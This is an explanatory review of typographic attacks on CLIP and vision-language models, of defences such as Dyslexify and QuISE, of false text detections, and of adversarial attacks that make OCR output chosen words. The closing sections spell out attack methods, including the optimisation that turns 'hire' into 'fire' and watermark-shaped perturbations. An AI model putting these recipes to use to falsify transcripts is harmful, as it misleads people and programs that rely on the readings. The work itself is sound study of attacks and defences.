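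LAION's selection method probably added to this. Its makers kept only picture-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored at 0.28 or higher for similarity, and CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat words visible in the picture. Lin and colleagues showed this by erasing the text in pictures and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels, which lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas in the shape of another picture's text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words.

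They also trained new models on 3 million picture-caption pairs each, to test how repeating caption words in the pictures affects object recognition. A ResNet-50 trained on a random sample labelled 20.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. One trained on pictures that contained text but none of the words in their captions scored 19.3%, and one trained on pairs in which every caption word was visible in the picture scored 1.2%. Text in the pictures therefore did little harm by itself. The damage came from captions that let the model succeed by reading alone, which is the same kind of shortcut as identifying a cow by the grass under it.

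### Handwritten notes and 99 models

The largest test with real handwriting is SCAM, a set of 1,162 photographs (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people with different phones photographed objects in homes, shops and streets. They put a sticky note beside each object with an unrelated English word or phrase on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words or phrases.

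The team made two altered versions of each photograph. In the first, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. In the second, they digitally added the same word back to the blank note, in a standard font and the colour of the original ink. Comparing the three versions isolates the effect of the writing, because the object, the note and the lighting stay the same.

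Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with a handwritten word than with a blank note, and 36 points lower with a digital word. A model that scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, chose the word more often than the object.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
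|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14, trained by OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| Same design, trained on CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words, which most research uses, are a good substitute for handwritten ones. For CLIP-type models that did well on the blank notes, the two kinds of word had the same outcome on about 85% of the photographs. The digital word fooled the average model on 95% of the photographs where the handwritten one had, but also on many where it had not. Tests with digital words may therefore overstate how often handwritten ones fool these models. Digital words did not fool the vision-language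 models more often overall, though the two kinds of word often fooled them on different photographs.

The number of weights in a CLIP-type model had no visible relation to its accuracy on SCAM. Training pictures mattered much more. Ten models with the same ViT-B-16 design, trained on different collections, scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the handwritten notes. The size of the patches a model cuts the picture into may matter too. With the same training pictures, a model with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7% and a similar one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%. Smaller patches preserve finer strokes, which could make the writing easier to read. Larger notes also lowered accuracy.

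In vision-language models, the language model can make up for a weak image encoder. All the LLaVA models use an OpenAI encoder that scores only 33.9% on its own, yet the version with 34 billion weights reached 84.9%. Llama 3.2 Vision scored lower, at 71.0%, despite having 90 billion weights. In a preliminary experiment, a LLaVA model built around an encoder that had done well on SCAM was not clearly more resistant to written words in the picture, and its overall performance fell.

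GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have had several successors since these tests, so the table doesn't show how often current models make this mistake. SCAM also gave the models only two answers to choose from, one of which was the written word. A model that describes a picture freely can mention both the clock and the note.

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere. They placed stickers naming the requested object elsewhere in the rooms. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some of these the robot fetched and delivered the wrong object. The robot stored each label in a map of the home, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view. But Iranmanesh and Liu had altered the robot to let CLIP overrule its usual object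 detector, which does not respond to written words. They also counted only the 59 of 1,199 episodes in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker. The study therefore shows how such an error can affect a robot's later steps, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a home.

### The parts of CLIP that carry words

Most of these tests use versions of CLIP that are vision transformers. A vision transformer has a token for each patch of the picture and one extra token, the class token, which collects a summary of the whole picture. CLIP's final embedding comes from the class token. Every layer contains several attention heads. Each head assigns the tokens weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much information the head copies from each patch to the class token.

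In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found where in the network written words reach the class token. They pasted misleading words onto pictures and trained two simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to name the object and one to name the word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, then climbed steeply to more than 99% in the second half of the network.

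To find the heads responsible, they put text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained almost none. They then scored each head by the share of its attention that fell on the text, leaving out the attention the class token pays to itself:

score = sum over pictures of (attention on text patches ÷ attention on all patches)

Suppose for one picture a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to the text and 0.3 to the rest of the picture. That picture adds 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67 to the head's score. A head that spread its attention evenly would get 0.14 if the text filled two of 14 rows of patches. In the smallest model, a few heads scored far above the average, all of them in the second half of the network.

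A head might attend to text without affecting the label, so Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention directly. In the example, they could raise the class token's share from 0.1 to 0.7 and shrink the others in proportion, to 0.2 for the text and 0.1 for the rest. Less information from the patches then reaches the class token through that head. Raising the class token's share weakened the written words' effect on the label, and lowering it strengthened that effect. This is good evidence that these heads at least partly cause the errors.

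### Switching the heads off

Dyslexify, the defence that Hufe and colleagues built on this finding, needs no retraining:

1. Rank all the heads by their score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero.
3. Keep it off only if accuracy improves on pictures with misleading words.
4. Go on to the next head. Stop when the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures would reach 1 percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

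Dyslexify switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the attention heads in five versions of CLIP. Accuracy on the main test, a set of ImageNet pictures with pasted words, rose by as much as 22.06 percentage points, from 46.70% to 68.76%. The model with that gain scored 83.24% without the words, so Dyslexify recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to them. None of the five models lost more than 0.66 points on the ordinary versions of these pictures. Some losses on other pictures were larger, and one model lost 1.74 points on photographs of aircraft.

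Hufe and colleagues also tried Dyslexify on a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading words lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. Medical pictures can contain writing, such as the "R" that marks the right side on an X-ray, so text could affect such a model even if no attacker added it.

Blurring the words is a much simpler defence than Dyslexify, and it did better on the main test. Hufe and colleagues used PaddleOCR's text detector to find the words and blurred them heavily before giving the picture to CLIP. The model that reached 68.76% with Dyslexify reached 79.56% with blurring, and the other four models also did better with blurring. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. However, blurring adds a detection step for every picture and fails wherever the detector misses the word, while Dyslexify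 changes the model once and adds no work afterwards.

### Concept localisation

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off, and its score shows only where a head looks, not what the head copies. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, deal with both points. Their method relies on the idea that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a head's outputs, as in the earlier account of superposition. They draw many random directions for each head. For each direction, they calculate how much the head's output would rise if it paid slightly more attention to patch j:

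attribution of patch j = Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F)

Here Aⱼ is the patch's share of attention, Vⱼ is the strength of the direction in that patch, and F is the attention-weighted average of Vⱼ over all patches. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text patch with strength 0.8 and a background patch with strength 0.2. F is then 0.5, so the text patch gets 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15 and the background patch gets 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15. If the positive values fall mainly on text, the head probably carries information about words.

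Most random directions match nothing meaningful. But a single head has far fewer dimensions than the whole network, and fewer features interfere with one another there, so a manageable number of random draws should include some useful directions. The calculation requires pictures with text pasted at known positions, but the objects in them don't need labels.

The same group later replaced the random directions with features learned for each head by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) selects heads either by the attribution to text patches described above or by clarity, the average similarity of the pictures that activate a feature. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, while those that activate a feature for a written word have little in common except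 the word, so low clarity suggests that a head responds to written words.

The table compares average accuracy over five versions of CLIP. It includes Defense-Prefix, an older method that learns an extra token to put in front of every label. The last three columns show accuracy on photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 (1,000 photos) | Disentangling (180 photos) | PAINT (110 photos) |
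|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Clarity, adaptive version | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The new methods' biggest lead is on Disentangling, which has only eight different written words. On PAINT, one photograph changes the score by almost a point, so the differences between Dyslexify and the new methods there mean little. The Dyslexify paper also reports higher figures, obtained with more data, including 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT. The lead on RTA-100, about two to five points depending on which figures one uses, is better evidence of an improvement because that set is larger.

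The adaptive version switches off a selected head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output for pictures without text. This reduces the loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to about 0.2 points, but weakens the protection.

### Changing the word instead of the model

All these methods except blurring need access to a model's internals or training on a CLIP-style model, so they can't be used with most commercial vision-language models. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) edit the picture instead in *QuISE*. They first tested two open models on 600 attacked pictures, each with a question, to find which property of a misleading word causes the error. The attack lowered average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Changes to the word's appearance that left it readable, such as a new font, a rotation or a mild blur, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while changes that altered or removed its meaning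 raised it to 86.6%. Heavy blurring, as in Hufe and colleagues' test, counts as removing the meaning because it makes the word unreadable.

A further test showed that a word has little influence if it has nothing to do with the question. QuISE, which stands for query-irrelevant semantic editing, therefore works as follows:

1. The model lists the text in the picture and selects any that might affect its answer to the question. A separate tool finds the text's position.
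2. QuISE makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected text in each with a different word, unrelated to both the question and the picture.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer to the original picture.

Suppose a picture shows a clock with a note reading "taxi", and we make two copies, changing the word to "violin" in one and "pepper" in the other. If someone asks what object the picture shows, the model should answer "clock" for both copies. If someone asks what the note says, the answers for the two copies will differ, and we keep the model's answer for the original picture, "taxi".

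Lu, Yin and Huang tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked pictures with three open models and GPT-4.1-mini. Across the models, it corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks and introduced errors into 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. These rates aren't comparable with the accuracies for CLIP, because the models and tasks differ.

The choice between concept localisation and QuISE depends mainly on access to the model and the work each question requires. Concept localisation needs the model's weights, but after one change the model runs as before. QuISE works through the ordinary interface of a commercial model, but a single question can require image editing and several calls to the model.

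### Pixels against words

A model that resists misleading words can still be fooled by adversarial perturbations. Fort (2021), in *Pixels still beat text*, pasted handwritten stickers onto small CIFAR-10 photographs. A sticker reading "BIRD" made CLIP label a dog as a bird. A barely visible perturbation then made CLIP label the same picture, with the sticker still on it, as a frog. When he added another sticker, the label tended to change to match it, and a further perturbation changed the label again.

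Stickers with the correct label raised CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures from 87.37% to 100%. Perturbations still changed CLIP's labels for these pictures as readily as for pictures without stickers.

Fort also limited where the perturbation could go. On a picture of a bird with a "DEER" sticker, perturbing the whole picture produced the label "automobile" with 98% confidence, and perturbing only the area outside the sticker produced it with 96%. When he perturbed only the sticker, with the same limit on each pixel, the label often didn't change. He suggested that the sticker's small area might be why. These are individual examples without success rates, so they show that changing pixels can override written words, but not how often. The comparison between perturbations and stickers is also uneven, because Fort needed CLIP's weights to compute the perturbations, while anyone can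 write a sticker.

### The cost of ignoring words

Fort's correct stickers also show why a model shouldn't ignore all writing. The word on a shop sign or medicine bottle is often the best evidence of what is in the picture, and a defence that suppresses words removes this evidence along with the misleading notes.

Hufe and colleagues tested how well CLIP could still read after Dyslexify altered it by having it pick the word in a picture from a short list. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Across all the models and two list lengths, accuracy fell by about 9 to 30 percentage points. They therefore recommend the altered models only where misleading text is a greater risk than unread text. Misleading text is usually not the greater risk for an alt-text tool that describes posters and screenshots.

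The same conflict appears in training. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that writes captions and answers questions, on 3 million pairs of different kinds. The first two columns show its accuracy on questions, and the last two show a standard caption score, where higher is better.

| Training pictures | Questions about objects and scenes | Questions that require reading | Captions for ordinary photos | Captions that require reading |
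|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 71.1% | 15.4% | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| Only pictures with text | 68.9% | 19.1% | 108.9 | 92.1 |
| Only pictures without text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 116.2 | 41.5 |

Training on text greatly improved the captions that require reading but made results elsewhere modestly worse. Training on the pairs whose match depended most on visible words made BLIP worse at ordinary pictures, with little or no further improvement in reading.

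Dyslexify also gives vision-language models only partial protection from misleading text. It keeps words out of the class token, but models such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, which still encode the writing. Liu and colleagues' concept localisation removes more of the writing by setting the selected heads' output to zero for every token. They report large gains in answering questions about pictures with misleading text, but the model loses whatever those heads contributed to reading useful text.

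QuISE avoids part of the conflict because it determines separately for each question whether the text matters. Its check can still fail when a label is accurate. Suppose a jar of white powder is labelled "salt" and someone asks what is in it. If QuISE replaces the label with "violin" in one copy of the picture and "pepper mill" in another, the model may use only the powder and answer "sugar" both times. Because the two answers agree, QuISE would replace the correct answer, "salt", with "sugar".

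## Why do text detectors find text where there is none?

Text detectors sometimes report writing where there is none, for example on fences, brick walls and decorative borders. Letters come in too many fonts, sizes and scripts for a detector to look for each one, so it looks for properties that nearly all printed text shares, and many ordinary objects have those properties too. *WordFence* (2017) lists signs, icons and textures among the patterns that resemble text, and reports that detectors at the time produced many false positives that later steps had to filter out.

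### What letters have in common

The designers of older detectors wrote formulas for these properties by hand. Li, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *Characterness*, first find patches of nearly uniform brightness that stand out from their surroundings. They then calculate three cues for each patch:

- **Stroke width.** Most typefaces use lines of fairly even thickness. The program measures the distance from each point on the patch's centre line to the nearest edge, then divides the variance of these distances by the square of their mean. Letters tend to have low values.
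- **Contrast.** The program compares the colours inside the patch with those around it. Letters tend to have high values, because people choose colours that make text readable.
- **Paired edges.** A stroke has two sides, and the brightness changes in opposite directions across them. The program sorts the edge pixels into four directions (right, up, left and down), counts them as w₁ to w₄, and calculates √((w₁ − w₃)² + (w₂ − w₄)²) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄). Letters tend to have values near zero.

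Suppose a white fence picket in front of a dark hedge is 10 pixels wide and 200 tall. The distance from its centre line to the nearest edge is about 5 pixels almost everywhere, so the stroke-width value is close to zero. The long sides have 200 edge pixels each, in opposite directions, and the short sides have 10 each, so the paired-edge value is zero. The contrast is high. The picket therefore scores very well as a letter on all three cues, and it has the same shape as a lower-case "l".

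The program combines the cues using Bayes' rule, based on how often letters and other patches had each value in a set of training photographs. Because letters usually appear in groups, it then tends to give nearby patches the same label if their colours and stroke widths are similar. A line of text must have at least two patches close together, and any further patch must lie within 30 degrees of the line's direction. This removes isolated scratches and spots, but it makes the error on the fence more likely, since the pickets are identical and stand in a row.

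| Pattern | What it shares with text |
|---|---|
| Fence | Strips of even width with parallel edges, regularly spaced in a row |
| Brick wall | Mortar lines of even width, and equal shapes in straight rows |
| Windows | Dark shapes with closed outlines, equal in size and spacing |
| Foliage | Thin stems and strong edges between light and dark |
| Decorative border | Repeated strokes of similar width along a line |
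| Small icons | A few even strokes in a colour that contrasts with the background |

Foliage matches text least well. A leaf whose edge distances run 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 has a stroke-width value of 0.20, while a letter with distances of 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 has about 0.01. But a tree has thousands of leaves, stems and gaps, so a few are likely to match by chance. Icons match much better, which causes trouble for checkers that look for text in app screenshots.

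Li and colleagues tested the cues on a standard set of photographs from a 2011 text-reading competition:

| Cues used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (grouping only) | 53% | 67% |
| Paired edges | 58% | 65% |
| Contrast | 64% | 63% |
| Stroke width | 71% | 63% |
| All three | 80% | 62% |

Together, the cues cut the share of false reports from 47% to 20% but lowered recall by 5 points. Most of the remaining false reports were objects whose cue values resembled those of letters, so a stricter cut-off on the same cues would also remove real letters. The program already missed some letters in unusual fonts because their cue values were not similar enough to those of text.

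### Why doubtful patches survive

Detectors are designed to keep many doubtful patches, because a later step can discard a false candidate but can't recover text that an earlier step threw away. *Text Flow* (2016) describes the usual sequence for detectors of that period. The first step finds candidates and accepts many non-text patches to improve recall. Later steps remove false candidates, join the rest into lines, and check the lines.

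*Robust Text Detection in Natural Scene Images* (2013) describes a detector with a cautious removal step, which discards a group of possible letters only if the probability that the group isn't text reaches a cut-off. If a character classifier is right with probability p and rejects n of the group's m possible letters, the chance of this result is p^(m−n) × (1−p)^n for real text and (1−p)^(m−n) × p^n for anything else. The detector calculates the probability that the group isn't text by combining these chances with the general frequency of text.

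With p = 0.9, and one group in ten being text, consider a group of three shapes, two of which the classifier has rejected. The probability that the group isn't text is

(0.081 × 0.9) ÷ (0.081 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988

With a cut-off of 0.995, the detector keeps the group even though it is almost certainly not text. On the paper's validation data, that cut-off kept 92.95% of the text and removed 95.25% of the non-text candidates. Those are good rates, but in a photograph with 1,000 non-text candidates, the detector would still pass about 48 of them to the next step.

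### Learned detectors and texture

Newer detectors replace hand-written formulas with features learned from photographs in which people have marked the text. But the network learns whatever separates text from everything else in those photographs. If everything else is mostly sky and bare walls, the network can identify text by the presence of texture alone, much as an image classifier can identify a cow by the grass under it.

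Ibrahim, Abbott and Hussein (2016) tried to prevent false detections when they built the dataset described in *An Image Dataset of Text Patches in Everyday Scenes*. It contains about 354,000 patches, each 32 pixels square, for training networks to tell text from non-text. Background patches greatly outnumbered text patches, so the researchers had to drop most of the background patches, and they used edge pixel counts to keep the ones with the most texture. Two networks trained on this set still labelled 4.2% and 5.7% of the textured background patches as text. A 640 by 480 pixel photograph contains 300 patches of this size, so if foliage or brickwork filled the frame, these rates would give 13 to 17 false patches.

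When Ibrahim and colleagues chose the background patches at random instead, the false-positive rates were lower, at 2.2% and 5.4%. But the test patches were also random and probably plainer, so the lower rates don't show that random selection trains a better network. One network also missed 27.1% of the text in the random version, compared with 16.2% in the textured one.

Later designs are more accurate but can still make the same mistake. *CentripetalText* (Sheng, Chen and Lian, 2021) reports a precision of 90.5% on photographs with curved text, and shows a case where its detector marked a decorative pattern as text. It doesn't report how often this happens, and some of the 9.5% of detections counted as wrong may be badly placed boxes around real words.

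### From a carved border to a word

Like the design in the first section, the detector by Sheng and colleagues scores every pixel and groups those above a cut-off of 0.2. These groups cover only the core of each piece of text. The network also predicts a shift for every pixel, and any pixel whose shift lands in a core is added to that piece of text.

Imagine a photograph of a picture frame with three carved curls in a row. A detector gives these scores, invented for the example, to five points along the carving:

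| Curl | Gap | Curl | Gap | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

All five points join into one region at a cut-off of 0.2, and also at the pixel cut-off of 0.3 in PaddleOCR's sample settings. Their average score is 0.64, above the 0.6 those settings require, so the detector keeps the box. A pixel cut-off of 0.5 would remove the gaps but leave three separate pieces with higher averages. Requiring an average of 0.7 would discard the original box, but also any faint caption that scored 0.64.

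The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection*, looked for patients' details printed on medical scans. They lowered a text threshold in the open-source reader EasyOCR to 0.2 because this helped avoid missing single letters, such as the "L" and "R" that mark left and right. But false positives can also do harm. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) shows a scan in which software meant to erase text also altered the image of part of the patient's anatomy.

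Once the detector has kept the box around the carving, the recogniser processes it slice by slice, as Tesseract does. For a slice through a curl, it might give a score of 0.55 to "S", 0.25 to "8", 0.10 to the blank and 0.10 to everything else. In the gaps between curls, the blank gets the highest score. The software then merges consecutive duplicates, drops the blanks and outputs "SSS".

A recogniser that labels each slice of a picture with a character or a blank could return no text by labelling every slice blank. But it has no symbol for "this is not writing", and if every training picture contained text, it is unlikely to have learned to output only blanks.

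### Rejecting the box afterwards

Software can still discard the result if the recogniser's confidence is low. A cut-off of 0.6 would remove "SSS", whose letters score 0.55. The cut-off fails when an object is shaped like a letter. A picket looks like an "l" and a round window like an "O", so the recogniser may give either a score of 0.95. The score only measures how well an answer fits compared with the other available answers, as with the teapot that a classifier had to call a cat, a dog or a ship.

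A dictionary would also reject "SSS", but it would accept short words such as "I" and "a", which a single post or ring can produce by accident. The same check discards real text that isn't in the dictionary, such as prices, surnames and product codes. *Text Flow* reports that the context of a whole line makes false alarms easier to remove, though a long fence can also look like a line of text.

Sheng and colleagues expect a text reader to limit false detections effectively by using the meaning of the text, but they don't measure this. They report that a reader using their detector improved from 71.9% to 79.5% when it had a list of every word in the test pictures. No such list exists for ordinary photographs, and the gain could come from correcting misspelled words as well as from rejecting false boxes. *Redacted text detection using neural image segmentation methods* describes a detector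 for blacked-out passages in government documents whose overall results got worse when the output of Tesseract, a text reader, was used as an additional check.

### The truck camera

A check on the output can also miss the reader's mistakes if they happen to satisfy it. Zacharias, Teuchler and Bernier (2020), in *Image Processing Based Scene-Text Detection and Recognition with Tesseract*, met this problem when reading codes on detachable cargo containers, photographed by a camera on the back of a truck. Each code has four letters, a six-digit number and a check digit calculated from the other ten characters.

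Their software cropped the picture to the corner where the code appears, corrected the brightness and angle, and looked for dark shapes on a light background. It joined neighbouring shapes and kept a box only if its width and proportions suited a code. Tesseract then read the box, and the software accepted the reading if the check digit was correct. These limits on position and shape work because the camera always sees the same kind of object, so they would help little with photographs on a website.

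Zacharias and colleagues measured an accuracy of 89.7% on 3,000 pictures, but it fell to 49% when they counted false positives. In these cases, Tesseract had misread a digit in a real code rather than inventing words on a patterned surface. It had also reported a different check digit, which matched the misread number. A wrong code should pass the check by chance only about one time in ten, and the researchers thought the matches were too frequent to be accidental. They suggested that Tesseract might have learned the relationship between the characters, but did not establish the cause.

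They fixed the problem by cutting the box in two, reading the main code and the check digit separately, and allowing only numerals for the check digit. Tesseract could no longer use one part to alter its reading of the other, and the team reports that the false positives disappeared. Accuracy was 83% on a larger set of 7,450 pictures. Because the two sets differ, the rise from 49% doesn't measure the effect of the fix exactly.

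Text detectors sometimes draw boxes around patterns that contain no text. A separate network trained to distinguish text from textured backgrounds is a more independent check on these boxes than the confidence score of the recogniser that produced the characters.

### Why benchmarks miss the problem

Most tests of text detectors use photographs that contain text. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in most of the older datasets they describe, text is a major focus of the picture and usually near the centre. Precision on such datasets poorly predicts precision on collections with little text, as the earlier example of 200 photographs showed.

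If a detector finds eight real words per photograph and adds 0.8 false boxes on average, its precision is 8 ÷ 8.8, or 91%. On photographs without text, the same rate of false boxes gives a precision of zero. If the false boxes fall at random, 55% of those photographs will have at least one. The true figure could be lower, because some false boxes in benchmarks are fragments of real words, or higher for pictures full of brickwork, and we can't tell which from the 91%.

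The researchers saw a similar effect in the experiment on blacked-out passages. When they trained and tested the detector only on pages with such passages, precision was 96% and recall was 94%. Precision fell to 90% and recall to 92% when they added pages without any.

Scoring rules can penalize detectors for finding text on pages that have none. *GutenOCR* (2026) gives a detector a full score on such a page if it draws no boxes, and zero if it draws any. But this rule has little effect on the overall score if the benchmark has few pages without text. If 10 of 1,000 pages have no text, a detector that fails on all 10 loses only one percentage point.

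### Blank pages and unfamiliar scripts

Few, if any, published tests from 2025 or 2026 report how often current readers invent text on blank, textured or text-free images. Tests of invented text often use pictures that contain writing. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), for instance, examines what happens when meaningless strings replace real words. Truong and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented text much more often when it handled whole scans alone than when it worked with a separate text detector. But they don't report how often this happened on scans without text, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

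A vision-language reader may invent text on blank pages if its training data included no blank pages. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, found that a programming error had excluded every blank page from the training of an earlier version of their model, which then invented text when given one. They fixed the error and retrained the model, but its benchmark score stayed at 78.5, so the benchmark had not detected the fault. They don't report how often either version invented text.

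*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measured rate. It tested 14 vision-language models on pictures of sentences in 158 scripts, most of which the models could barely read, and recorded whether the models returned nothing. The table shows averages across all the scripts for some of the models.

| Model | Right script | Wrong script | Digits, symbols or other debris | Nothing |
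|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots.ocr | 15.8% | 38.3% | 3.8% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 6.5% | 63.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.6% | 72.1% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 70.2% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| olmOCR-2 | 14.4% | 81.7% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 14 | 12.5% | 68.4% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

These pictures contain text, so the figures are not false-positive rates. The instructions asked for a transcription without commentary, which may have made the models less likely to report that they couldn't read the script. Still, the large difference between dots.ocr and the others suggests that training affects how readily a model returns nothing. The olmOCR-2 result suggests that including blank pages in training doesn't teach a model to return nothing when it can't read the writing.

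Scoring does little to penalise guesses. Kargaran and colleagues measure the share of characters that are wrong and cap it at 100%. If the page contains text, an empty answer scores 100% error, so a wild guess can't score worse. A guess would score worse than an empty answer only on pages without text. *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* attributes similar guessing on damaged documents to training that rewards accuracy. It proposes training the model to put tags around passages that it rates as unreliable, so that a person or program can check them.

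Another approach is to keep empty pages away from the reader. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a document collection from which the developers removed blank and badly faded pages. They identified these pages from the image rather than the reader's output, because the reader sometimes produced text for empty pages. They also used a separate detector for endlessly repeated text, which blank pages can also trigger, and it caught 99.3% of the severe cases in their test. However, a blank-page filter won't stop a reader from finding text in a photograph of a brick wall, because the photograph isn't blank.

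## Why do text readers report the wrong words?

Text readers also make mistakes on real writing. Sometimes an attacker has altered the page so that the text reader outputs a different word. Other times the letters are unclear or the word is unusual, and the text reader outputs a more common word. These errors can be harder to notice than a string like "SSS" read from a carved border, because the wrong output is often an ordinary word that fits the sentence.

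### Turning a word into its opposite

In 2018, Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract with full access to its weights. They used gradients, as in the attacks on classifiers, but their target was a string of characters instead of a single label. Because Tesseract merges duplicates and drops blanks when it joins the slices of a line, several sequences can produce the same word. In a line three slices wide, five sequences produce "no". The probabilities here are invented:

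| Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n | o | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| n | o | o | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336 |
| n | o | blank | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144 |
| n | blank | o | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| blank | n | o | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014 |

The probability of "no" is the total, 0.718, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 0.33. The attacker picks a target text and searches for an altered image x′ that gives it a low loss while staying close to the original image x:

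minimise c × loss(x′, target text) + squared distance between x′ and x

Song and Shmatikov set the weight c to 20 for single words and ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

The output must have the right number of characters, each one correct, and it must make sense. Small random changes to a line of print usually produce gibberish or no output, and a person reading the transcript would notice. Song and Shmatikov therefore looked for pairs of words with similar spellings but opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire". They took 120 pairs from WordNet, a database of English words, and allowed two to four letter edits depending on the word's length. Both words in a pair had to be the same part of speech, so that swapping them kept the sentence grammatical.

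A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, such as one in which a manager hires a fire. Song and Shmatikov suggest scoring each altered sentence with a language model and dropping the unlikely ones. Dates need similar care, because changing the day of the week without changing the date may create a contradiction.

Tesseract output the opposite word for 79% of the 120 altered words in Courier and for 88% to 97% of them in the 15 other common fonts tested. It had read at least 96% of the unaltered words correctly in every font.

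The attack also worked on whole pages. In an email about NATO forces in Afghanistan, Tesseract transcribed "increase" as "decrease" in a statement about United States troop numbers. In another email, it misread the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, and the sender's name as Jerry instead of Terry. A check for odd language would probably miss such changes to dates and names.

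Plausible language matters less if only another program reads the transcript. Song and Shmatikov altered images of 250 short film reviews that a classifier had correctly labelled as positive or negative. When the classifier was given Tesseract's transcripts of the altered images, it labelled 5% correctly. One transcript contained the phrase "too mess too the Swashbucklers", which a person would question but the classifier processed like any other text.

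The attack had practical limits. Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the rest of the line, so the attack stopped working when an altered word was pasted into another document. It also failed on other readers, including OCRopus, which removes nearly all of the change by turning every pixel black or white. To survive printing and scanning, the change had to be about five times as large, and Tesseract often rejected such noisy images. The attack did work on one printed word, "superiority", which Tesseract read as "inferiority".

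### Watermarks, photographs and accent marks

Noise is easy to see on a clean white page. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) hid their changes to the image inside the shape of a watermark. At each step, they updated only the pixels inside that shape. They attacked a Chinese text reader that distinguishes 5,989 characters, using 158 sentences in which changing one character reversed the meaning.

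The watermark attack made the text reader output the attacker's chosen sentence in 60.8% of cases, compared with 92.4% when the noise could go anywhere in the image. Changes along the edges of the characters, which look like printing defects, succeeded in 87.3% of cases. In one example, the text reader got two characters of a driving licence number wrong.

When Chen and Xu gave the watermarked images to Tesseract, it output the chosen sentence for only 19.0% of them but made some error in 88.0%. Disrupting an unfamiliar reader is evidently much easier than making it output a particular text. An ordinary watermark, with no attack in it, also made the Chinese reader misread 37.9% of images and Tesseract 17.1%. An office that stamps "CONFIDENTIAL" across its documents could therefore cause similar errors by accident.

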